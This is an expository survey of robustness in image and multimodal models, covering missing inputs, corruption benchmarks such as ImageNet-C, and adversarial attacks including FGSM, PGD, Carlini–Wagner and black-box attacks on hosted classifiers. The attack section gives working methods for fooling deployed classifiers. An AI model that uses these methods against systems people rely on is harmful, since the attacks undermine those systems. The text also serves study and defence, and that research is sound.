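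Sui and colleagues proposed a repair, applied after training, that rotates the main input directions of one layer towards those of a text-only network. For the cross-attention network on SNLI-VE, it recovered 8.1 of the 20.3 points lost when the image was missing and lowered the score on full input by 0.1. Retraining the network on both complete and image-less examples recovered 13.6 points and lowered the full-input score by 0.9. Retraining took about a fifth longer than the repair when the repair's time included training the text-only network, so retraining looks like the better choice if images are likely to be missing.

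**Shared and specific representations.** ShaSpec extracts two kinds of features from each modality. One encoder, common to all modalities, produces shared features, which are trained to be similar across modalities. A separate encoder for each modality produces specific features. When a modality is missing, the network substitutes the average of the remaining modalities' shared features. This can restore information the modalities have in common, but not information that only the missing one recorded. When Zheng and colleagues compared three designs of similar size on two data sets with half the input missing, ShaSpec had the highest average AUROC, 0.80, against 0.74 and 0.70 for the others.

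Essl and colleagues share the later part of the network instead. It receives the average of the camera and lidar maps when both are available, and otherwise receives the one available map unchanged. They trained it on a shuffled mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined inputs. This raised BEVFusion-MIT's mAP from 1.1 to 20.0 without lidar, and from 56.4 to 64.5 without cameras.

**Routing among experts.** Grace-BEV has two experts that turn camera images into a map of the road. Expert A uses lidar distances to place what the cameras see, and expert B uses the images alone. A router summarises the lidar features by their average and maximum, computes a number α between 0 and 1, and mixes the two maps:

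F = α·F_A + (1 − α)·F_B

Zhang and colleagues first train expert B without lidar. They then freeze the experts and train the router and fusion layer with modality dropout. Finally, they train everything together. The average α falls from 0.81 with working lidar to about 0.49 with none.

Expert B seems to account for most of the benefit when lidar fails completely. In that case, the full system scored 32.8, and 31.6 when restricted to expert B. The camera-only detector from the first stage scored 32.6 by itself, so a car that switched to a spare camera-only detector would have done about as well. The router is more useful when lidar still partly works. With only 4 of the lidar's 32 laser beams left, the full system scored 46.9, compared with 32.6 when restricted to expert B.

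### Do complicated methods beat a simple one?

*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) rebuilt 19 multimodal methods and compared them with a simple baseline, SimBaMM, on nine data sets with up to 23 modalities. SimBaMM gives each modality its own encoder, turns the results into tokens and feeds them to a transformer. If a modality is missing, an attention mask excludes its tokens, and the transformer uses the rest. The study tuned all the methods under the same rules and made sure that no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating a version of SimBaMM with one token per modality by over one percentage point.

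They then removed modalities from a hospital data set of blood tests, X-rays and ECGs. Three methods designed for missing inputs, including ShaSpec and IMDer, did not reliably beat SimBaMM. IMDer, which uses diffusion to generate features for the missing modality, took 203 seconds for each pass through the training data, while SimBaMM took under 15.

This part of the comparison covers one data set and no expert-routing methods, so it doesn't rule out gains on other data sets or from expert routing. Rheude and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from settings tuned for SimBaMM may have favoured it. Still, anyone proposing a new remedy should compare it with a masked transformer whose training included incomplete examples. In driving, the comparison should also include a spare single-sensor model.

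### Holes in an image

A partly blocked image can be harder to handle than a missing one. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reported that every detector tested did worse with dirty camera lenses than with missing camera images. A uniformly black picture contributes little, but smears and specks create edges and textures that a network may mistake for parts of the scene.

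How a network handles a missing part of an image depends partly on its design. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels and can't skip a region, so someone must choose a colour to fill the gap. If the fill is black, the filters respond to the edges of the filled region as they would to those of a real object. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels on each side, and turns each patch into a token that also encodes its position. With patches of that size, a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens. Because attention can average over any number of tokens, an engineer can delete those for the missing region and run the network on the rest.

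Transformers can also classify images that have large parts blacked out. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches covering half of each photograph in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. A small transformer still classified 70% correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing. Training may explain some of this gap, because that transformer is usually trained partly on images with random rectangles erased. Scattered patches are also an easier test than one solid hole, since they usually leave some of every part of the object visible.

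### Explaining a model by deleting pixels

Many tools that explain a classifier's decision rely on missing pixels. LIME, a popular example, divides a photograph into regions and makes many copies with different regions greyed out. It then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs:

f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_kz_k

Here zⱼ is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and f(z) is the probability the model gives to a label such as "dog". A large wⱼ supposedly means region j was important to the decision.

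But if the model wasn't trained on images with greyed-out regions, wⱼ combines the effect of losing the region with the effect of adding a grey shape. Suppose the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when a patch of grass is greyed out. The model may have been using the grass as a clue, or the grey shape may have disrupted its prediction, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out patches, a convolutional network's predictions shifted towards unrelated labels such as "crossword puzzle", even when much of the object remained visible. Deleting tokens from a vision transformer largely avoided the shift, which made the resulting explanations more reliable. This helps only if the model in use is a transformer, because an explanation of a transformer's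 decision does not explain a convolutional network's, even if both give the same label.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) had dealt with the problem by retraining. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, they ranked each image's pixels by estimated importance, replaced the top-ranked share with a constant colour in both training and test images, and trained a new network on the result. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Several popular ranking methods did no better than random rankings. Retraining made a large difference. A network retrained with 90% of pixels removed at random still scored about 64% on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on intact images.

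Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, as constant imputation does when the same fill appears in training and in use, but the test then measures a new network, which can learn from clues that the original ignored. If a photograph contains both a dog's face and its collar, and the original network used only the face, a retrained network may do almost as well from the collar. The test would then rate the face as unimportant, although the original decision depended on it. Training the original network with random patches removed would avoid this problem, because the test could then use the deployed model itself, which would already have seen inputs of this kind.

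## How much accuracy do noise, blur and bad weather cost?

Noise, blur and bad weather can cut a model's accuracy by about half. The convolutional network ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76% of clean ImageNet photographs but only 39% of the images in ImageNet-C, a standard test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the same photographs. People do much better on damaged images, so the damage often still leaves enough information to name the object.

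### People and networks on the same images

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. They distorted the photographs at five strengths, using either blur or Gaussian noise, a random change to each pixel drawn from a bell curve. Each person saw the most distorted version of a photograph first, and a clearer one only after a wrong answer, so nobody could recognise a dog from having seen a clearer version. They gave three networks the same test. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people were far more accurate on distorted ones. Training the networks further (fine-tuning) on blurred or noisy images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

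The comparison was limited because the networks had only 250 dog photographs for fine-tuning, while people could consult examples of each breed as they answered and typically spent about six seconds on a clean image.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. People then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". The experiments covered twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. People and three well-known networks did about equally well on minor colour changes. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly with low contrast and by a larger margin with noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their guesses across the categories.

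Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on distorted images, using far more data than Dodge and Karam had. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to similar ones. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either scored close to chance (about 6% with 16 categories) on the other. Training on eight distortions at once did not solve the problem. When the training left out one of these two noises, accuracy on that noise was 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

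A test that uses the same corruptions as training can therefore greatly overstate how a model will cope with new ones.

### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which makes 3.75 million test images. Where possible, they varied the effect between images, so each foggy photograph has its own fog pattern. The rules allow training on other distortions but discourage training on the 15 in the test. Researchers can tune their methods on four extra corruptions, including mud or rain on the lens.

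The table gives average error rates over the five severities, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's scores. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, is the benchmark's baseline.

| Group | Corruptions | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (from the random arrival of light), impulse (from faulty bits) | 90% | 74% |
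| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 81% | 65% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 77% | 54% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | 71% | 54% |

The averages hide large differences. ResNet-50's error ranges from about 32% when only the brightness changes to about 77% under impulse noise.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a model's errors with AlexNet's on the same corruption. If E_{s,c} is the model's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

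CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E^AlexNet_{s,c}

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions and expresses it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. A second measure therefore subtracts the clean error first, leaving only the errors that the corruption adds:

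Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E^AlexNet_{s,c} − E^AlexNet_clean)

Suppose that for one corruption the baseline's errors at the five severities are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and its clean error is 43.5%. A newer model has errors of 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%, and a clean error of 24%. Its corruption error is 265/395, or 67%. Its relative corruption error is (265 − 120)/(395 − 217.5), or 82%. The newer model's average error on corrupted images is 26 points lower than the baseline's, but most of that gain comes from better clean accuracy, since its clean error is 19.5 points lower.

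### Were newer networks more robust?

In the 2019 results, clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, and mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100 to 76.7. But ResNet-50 was slightly worse than AlexNet on relative mCE, which measures how much error corruption adds. It scored 105.0 against AlexNet's 100, with corruption adding about 37 percentage points to its error and 35 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed.

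That conclusion depends partly on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, since it classified only 56.5% of clean images correctly. It kept about 37% of that accuracy on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 kept just over half of its own. By that measure, ResNet-50 was more robust, though it still misclassified most corrupted images.

Some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, had a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2 and its relative mCE was 88.6. A larger version reached an mCE of 62.2. Applying a standard denoising filter to the images first raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter blurred fine detail in images that had little noise to remove.

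### Predictions that change from frame to frame

A model can also be unstable under changes too slight to count as damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested this with ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it slowly brightens, tilts or grows. There are ten kinds of change. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

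FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)]

The inner sum runs from the second frame to the last, and the bracket equals 1 when two neighbouring frames get different labels. Noise has no natural order, so the comparison for noise is with the clean first frame instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten changes gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

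ResNet-50 had an mFR of 58.0. When the picture moved by one pixel, ResNet-50 changed its label at roughly one step in twenty. ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its label at 15.6% of steps as the picture was rescaled. Unlike mCE, the flip rate ignores whether the labels are right, so a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label would score zero, the best possible result.

### Training on noise

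Adding the right amount of noise to training images can also make a model more robust to other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on an even mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

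Part of that gain came from training on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. But accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the twelve corruptions other than noise. A likely reason is that heavy noise hides fine texture, so the network must rely more on large shapes, which blur and compression leave largely intact.

This seems to conflict with the failure to transfer even between two kinds of noise, but Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much heavier noise. The gains are not uniform, however. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier work in which training on Gaussian noise made networks less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

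Gaussian noise is only one possible distribution. In adversarial noise training, a second network, the generator, learns a distribution that causes the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible. The classifier then trains on that noise:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ:  E over (x, y) and δ ~ p_φ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the generator, and δ is noise of a fixed L2 size. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular photograph. In the basic version, it draws the noise for each pixel independently. The two networks train in turn, and a fifth of each batch carries noise from earlier versions of the generator, which helps the classifier retain what it learned.

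Adversarial noise training worked well against the noise it was designed for. The typical L2 norm of generated noise needed to cause an error rose from about 16 to 95. Accuracy on ImageNet-C reached 51.1%, whereas ordinary adversarial training, which tailors perturbations to each image, lowered it in the same study. But the extra complexity of adversarial noise training mostly helped with noise. On the twelve other corruptions, it scored 47.7%, barely above the 47.1% from training with plain Gaussian noise.

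### Mixing simple edits

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used varied edits instead of noise. Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, so a method that rarely repeats itself should encourage more general features. For each photograph x, AugMix draws three chains of one to three random edits, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours. It blends the three results, then blends the mixture with the original:

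x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x))

The c's are the chains, the w's are random weights that add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of edits can make a photograph unrecognisable, and blending reduces that risk. The method excludes edits that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness changes, along with all noise and blur.

AugMix also penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same photograph. It makes two altered copies and adds a term to the usual loss:

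L = ℓ(p, y) + λ·JS(p, p₁, p₂)

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the original and its copies, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average. With two labels, "dog" and "cat", the divergence is zero if all three versions get a 0.9 probability of "dog", and about 0.06 if one copy gets 0.6 instead.

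On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. It also cut the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from varying the images with random chains of edits, which alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

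The baseline of 80.6 differs from the earlier 76.7 because it comes from a separately trained ResNet-50. Later studies report mCEs of 65.3 and 72.8 for AugMix. Differences of a few points between papers may reflect training details, so comparisons within one study are more reliable.

### Adjusting to conditions in use

Another approach keeps training the same and adjusts the network when conditions change. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between other layers. For each channel (roughly, the output of one filter), the layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. When the network is used after training, both normally come from the training images.

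Suppose a channel's responses had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog reduces these to 0.5 and 0.25. A response of 0.75 is strong for a foggy image, since it is one standard deviation above the mean. But the normalization layer still uses the training statistics, so it converts 0.75 to −1.25 and passes a weak response to the later layers, even though the filter detected its pattern.

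Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated the statistics from the corrupted test images, which requires no labels. With only a few images the new estimates are unreliable, so they combined the two means:

μ = N/(N + n)·μ_train + n/(N + n)·μ_test

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the training statistics get. With N = 16 and a single test image, that image has a weight of 1/17.

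| ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 |
| Adapted to one image | 71.4 |
| Adapted to eight images | 65.0 |
| Adapted to all images with the same corruption and severity | 62.2 |

Adaptation also helped networks that had been trained for robustness. It lowered AugMix's mCE from 65.3 to 51.0, and the mCE of a network trained on adversarial noise from 63.4 to 53.6. It did not help a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. That network may already have learned to handle many of these conditions.

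The full gain requires a run of images with the same corruption. A car driving through steady fog would produce one, but a website that receives photographs from many different cameras might not. The contents of the images also matter. ImageNet-C has a balanced mixture of classes, whereas a car's camera on a motorway may record almost nothing but road and vehicles. The statistics would then change with the scene as well as the weather, and adapting to them could reduce accuracy.

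### Do the gains carry over to other corruptions?

Even when the test corruptions are left out of training, the training images may contain something similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid copies of an image, each shifted or rotated slightly. Overlaid shifted copies look very like blur, and the networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images, although none of their training images had motion blur.

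To measure such similarities, they recorded how each edit or corruption changed the output of a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. They calculated the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 randomly sampled training edits. The closest edit matters more than the average one because a network can learn from a distortion that appears in only a small share of its training images. Across 512 combinations of nine basic edits, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

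Mintun and colleagues then built a test, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the severities so that the two tests would be about equally hard for an ordinary network. In the table, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and DeepAugment alters the image's representation inside a network. The last column compares each method's improvement over standard training on the two tests.

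| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix kept much of its advantage. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which supports similarity as the explanation. Broad mixtures of edits still seem worthwhile because they are more likely to include something close to an unforeseen corruption. Mintun and colleagues give glare as an example of an important corruption a benchmark might miss, and recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

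### Fog that thickens with distance

ImageNet-C also takes no account of how far away things are. Its motion blur smears a nearby chair and a distant wall equally, whereas a moving camera blurs the chair more. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the geometry of each scene to make more realistic corruptions. Their fog follows a standard optical formula:

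I = R·t + A·(1 − t),  with t = exp(−βd)

R is the clean pixel, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the thickness of the fog. t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.05 per metre, t is 61% at 10 metres but only 8% at 50, so a nearby car stays visible while a pedestrian farther down the road almost disappears. Adding the same amount of fog to every pixel would not reproduce this difference.

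The set has 20 corruptions. Some keep only the near or far part of a scene in focus. Others add a flash or shadows, apply video compression, or move the viewpoint until one object partly hides another. For corruptions with an equivalent in the older test, Kar and colleagues matched the average visual similarity to the clean images, so by that measure neither version distorts the images more on average. For ordinary photographs, a network estimates the distances in the scene, so the method also works on ImageNet.

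Methods meant to improve robustness did much worse under these corruptions than on clean images. The weaknesses that the corruptions exposed agreed well with those found using photorealistic graphics, which take more resources to produce. Most of the experiments tested estimates of depth and surface orientation, so they are weaker evidence about classifiers. The corruptions are also simulated, and any error in the estimated distances carries over into the fog or blur.

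### Recent methods on all three tests

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tried to improve a network's filters between rounds of training. Their method keeps the filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted and replaces the rest with flipped or shuffled copies of the ones it kept.

| mCE | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
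| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50 with the new method | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| AugMix with the new method | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

The new method lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, and it reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 74.5%. Adding it to AugMix made the score on ImageNet-C-bar slightly worse. But AugMix alone improved results at least as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C, so the drop that Mintun and colleagues found may depend on how the network is trained. ConvNeXt, a newer network trained with a modern recipe, had an mCE of 53.6 on ImageNet-C without the new method, which suggests that the choice of network and training recipe can matter far more than adding a specialised method.

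Part of the problem may arise during ordinary training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues compared a network's internal responses to clean and corrupted images throughout training. In the early layers, the responses were most similar near the start and then diverged. Freezing those layers early raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Letting them train and later resetting them to an earlier state gave 43.1%, or 46.5% with stronger augmentation. These simple changes help, but even the best result is below the 48.3% that Rusak and colleagues measured for AugMix in 2020.

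## How are adversarial inputs made?

To make an adversarial input, an attacker searches for a small change that raises the model's loss, or that lowers the score of the correct label until another label scores higher. Attacks differ in how they search and in how much the attacker must know about the model. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) trace the idea to before deep learning in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, citing 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the e-mails. Attacks on deep networks drew far more attention because the changes could be almost invisible.

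### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image to x that a network would give a chosen wrong label, l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

This is hard to solve directly because the label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

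minimise over δ:  c·‖δ‖ + ℓ(f(x + δ), l)

A larger c gives more priority to keeping the change small than to producing the wrong label l. They solved this problem for different values of c with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to find the smallest change that still produced l.

The search succeeded for every image on every network tested. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard to read, only reduced it to 51%.

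They also found that the altered images could fool other networks. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes, while C had A's design but learned from the other half. The table shows the error rates on images altered to fool A.

| Change to the images | A | B (same data, different design) | C (same design, different data) |
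|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, probably because they move an image just past the point where A changes its answer, and that point is slightly different in B and C. Larger changes in the same direction transferred much better.

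### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple model has this weakness. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who matches each change of ε to the sign of its weight raises the score by

ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε·m·d

where d is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class model that uses the standard logistic formula to turn scores into probabilities, a shift of 5.9 can cut the probability of the correct class from 95% to 5%.

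Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that many are close to linear over short distances, because designers favour components that make training easy. They therefore treated the loss as a straight-line function of the input and used the signs of its slopes:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues takes many.

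For a linear classifier the method is exact. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the attacked images at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changed its label for a photograph when every pixel value changed by about one brightness step. These results fit the linear account, although researchers still disagree about whether near-linearity is the main reason networks are vulnerable to these attacks.

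### Why repeated steps work better

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. Suppose an attacker may change two pixels by up to 4 brightness levels each, and changes of a and b raise the loss by 2a + b − 0.4ab. At the start both slopes are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels by 4, which raises the loss by 5.6. But the slope for the second pixel is 1 − 0.4a, which turns negative once a exceeds 2.5. An attacker who changes each pixel by one level at a time and recomputes the slopes after each step would brighten both pixels at first, then darken the second. After ten steps the changes would be 4 and −4, and the loss would have risen by 10.4, the largest increase possible within the limit.

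In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this approach with steps of one brightness level, cutting back any value that moved more than the budget ε from the original. They tested it on Inception v3, a convolutional network, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget to 32 brightness levels lowered it little further. The repeated method reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet at budgets from 2 to 32. Repeated steps towards the label with the lowest probability caused errors in over 99% of cases.

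Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version of this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the closest one inside it. With an L∞ budget of 8, a value that started at 100 and has reached 109 goes back to 108. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change. If the budget is 5, it multiplies a change of length 6 by 5/6.

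PGD follows the gradient of the loss uphill, so it can stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, and none was much higher than the rest. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

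The number of steps also affects how robust a model appears. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images and tested it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

### Attacking the margin between labels

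PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the smallest change, with a better penalty. Their L2 attack solves

minimise over δ:  ‖δ‖₂² + c·max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ , −κ )

where t is the label the attacker wants and the Zs are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 8 and "cat" has 5, and the attacker wants "cat". The margin is 3. With κ = 0, the penalty pushes the image to change until "cat" draws level, and then stops. With κ = 5 it keeps pushing until "cat" leads by 5, which gives a more confident error that is more likely to transfer.

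The attack uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as ½(tanh w + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and searches over w.

Attacks use logits because the gradient of the usual loss can vanish. Defensive distillation, a training method and then a leading defence, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made logits about 80 times larger. If the correct label's logit leads by 200, the probability of any other label is at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and the gradient of the loss to zero, which leaves an attack with no direction to follow. The margin between the logits still has a usable gradient, and the new attacks, which use this margin, succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks.

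Carlini and Wagner also compared attacks on Inception v3, letting each use as large an L∞ budget as it needed. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded and, in brackets, its average budget, on a scale where one brightness step is about 0.004.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
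| Repeated gradient steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

A single step was enough to cause an error, but it almost never produced a particular label. Most of the improvement came from repeating the steps. The margin penalty reduced the size of the change further, but the attack took about ten times as long as repeated gradient steps. The margin does not always help. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 30 PGD steps with the margin loss left accuracy at 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% left by 20 ordinary steps. The margin is most useful when a defence has flattened the usual loss.

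### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who does not have a model's parameters cannot compute its input gradient. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) worked around this by training a substitute model. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service, which trained a digit classifier on it. The service returned only predicted labels and did not reveal the classifier's design. Acting as the attacker, they then drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and asked the service to label them.

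They trained a substitute on these labels. For each image, they used the substitute's gradient to find a direction in which its answer was changing, moved the image a small step that way, and had MetaMind label the result. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The substitute was only 67% accurate, yet at ε = 0.3 MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 78.7% of the images made to fool the substitute. A substitute that started from 150 real MNIST images raised this to 84.2%. The same method caused error rates of 96.2% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.9% on one hosted by Google.

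*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that those two attacks took only 800 queries each. It also found that adversarial inputs transfer between different kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. However, the researchers had created these classifiers for the test, and perturbations with a budget of 0.3 are plainly visible on MNIST images.

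Adversarial inputs transfer less reliably to a network trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and seven steps of PGD computed on that network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they built the attack on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images, when they built it on an ordinarily trained network.

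**Estimating the gradient.** An attacker can also measure the slopes by querying the model itself, without a substitute. *ZOO* (2017) estimated the slope for individual pixel values by changing each one slightly and recording how the output changed. The method matched the success of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack but takes many queries. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, and measuring each slope takes two queries, one with the value raised and one with it lowered, so measuring them all once would take over half a million queries.

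Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. They drew n random directions uᵢ, queried the model a small distance σ away on both sides, and averaged:

∇P ≈ 1/(2nσ) · Σᵢ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ]·uᵢ

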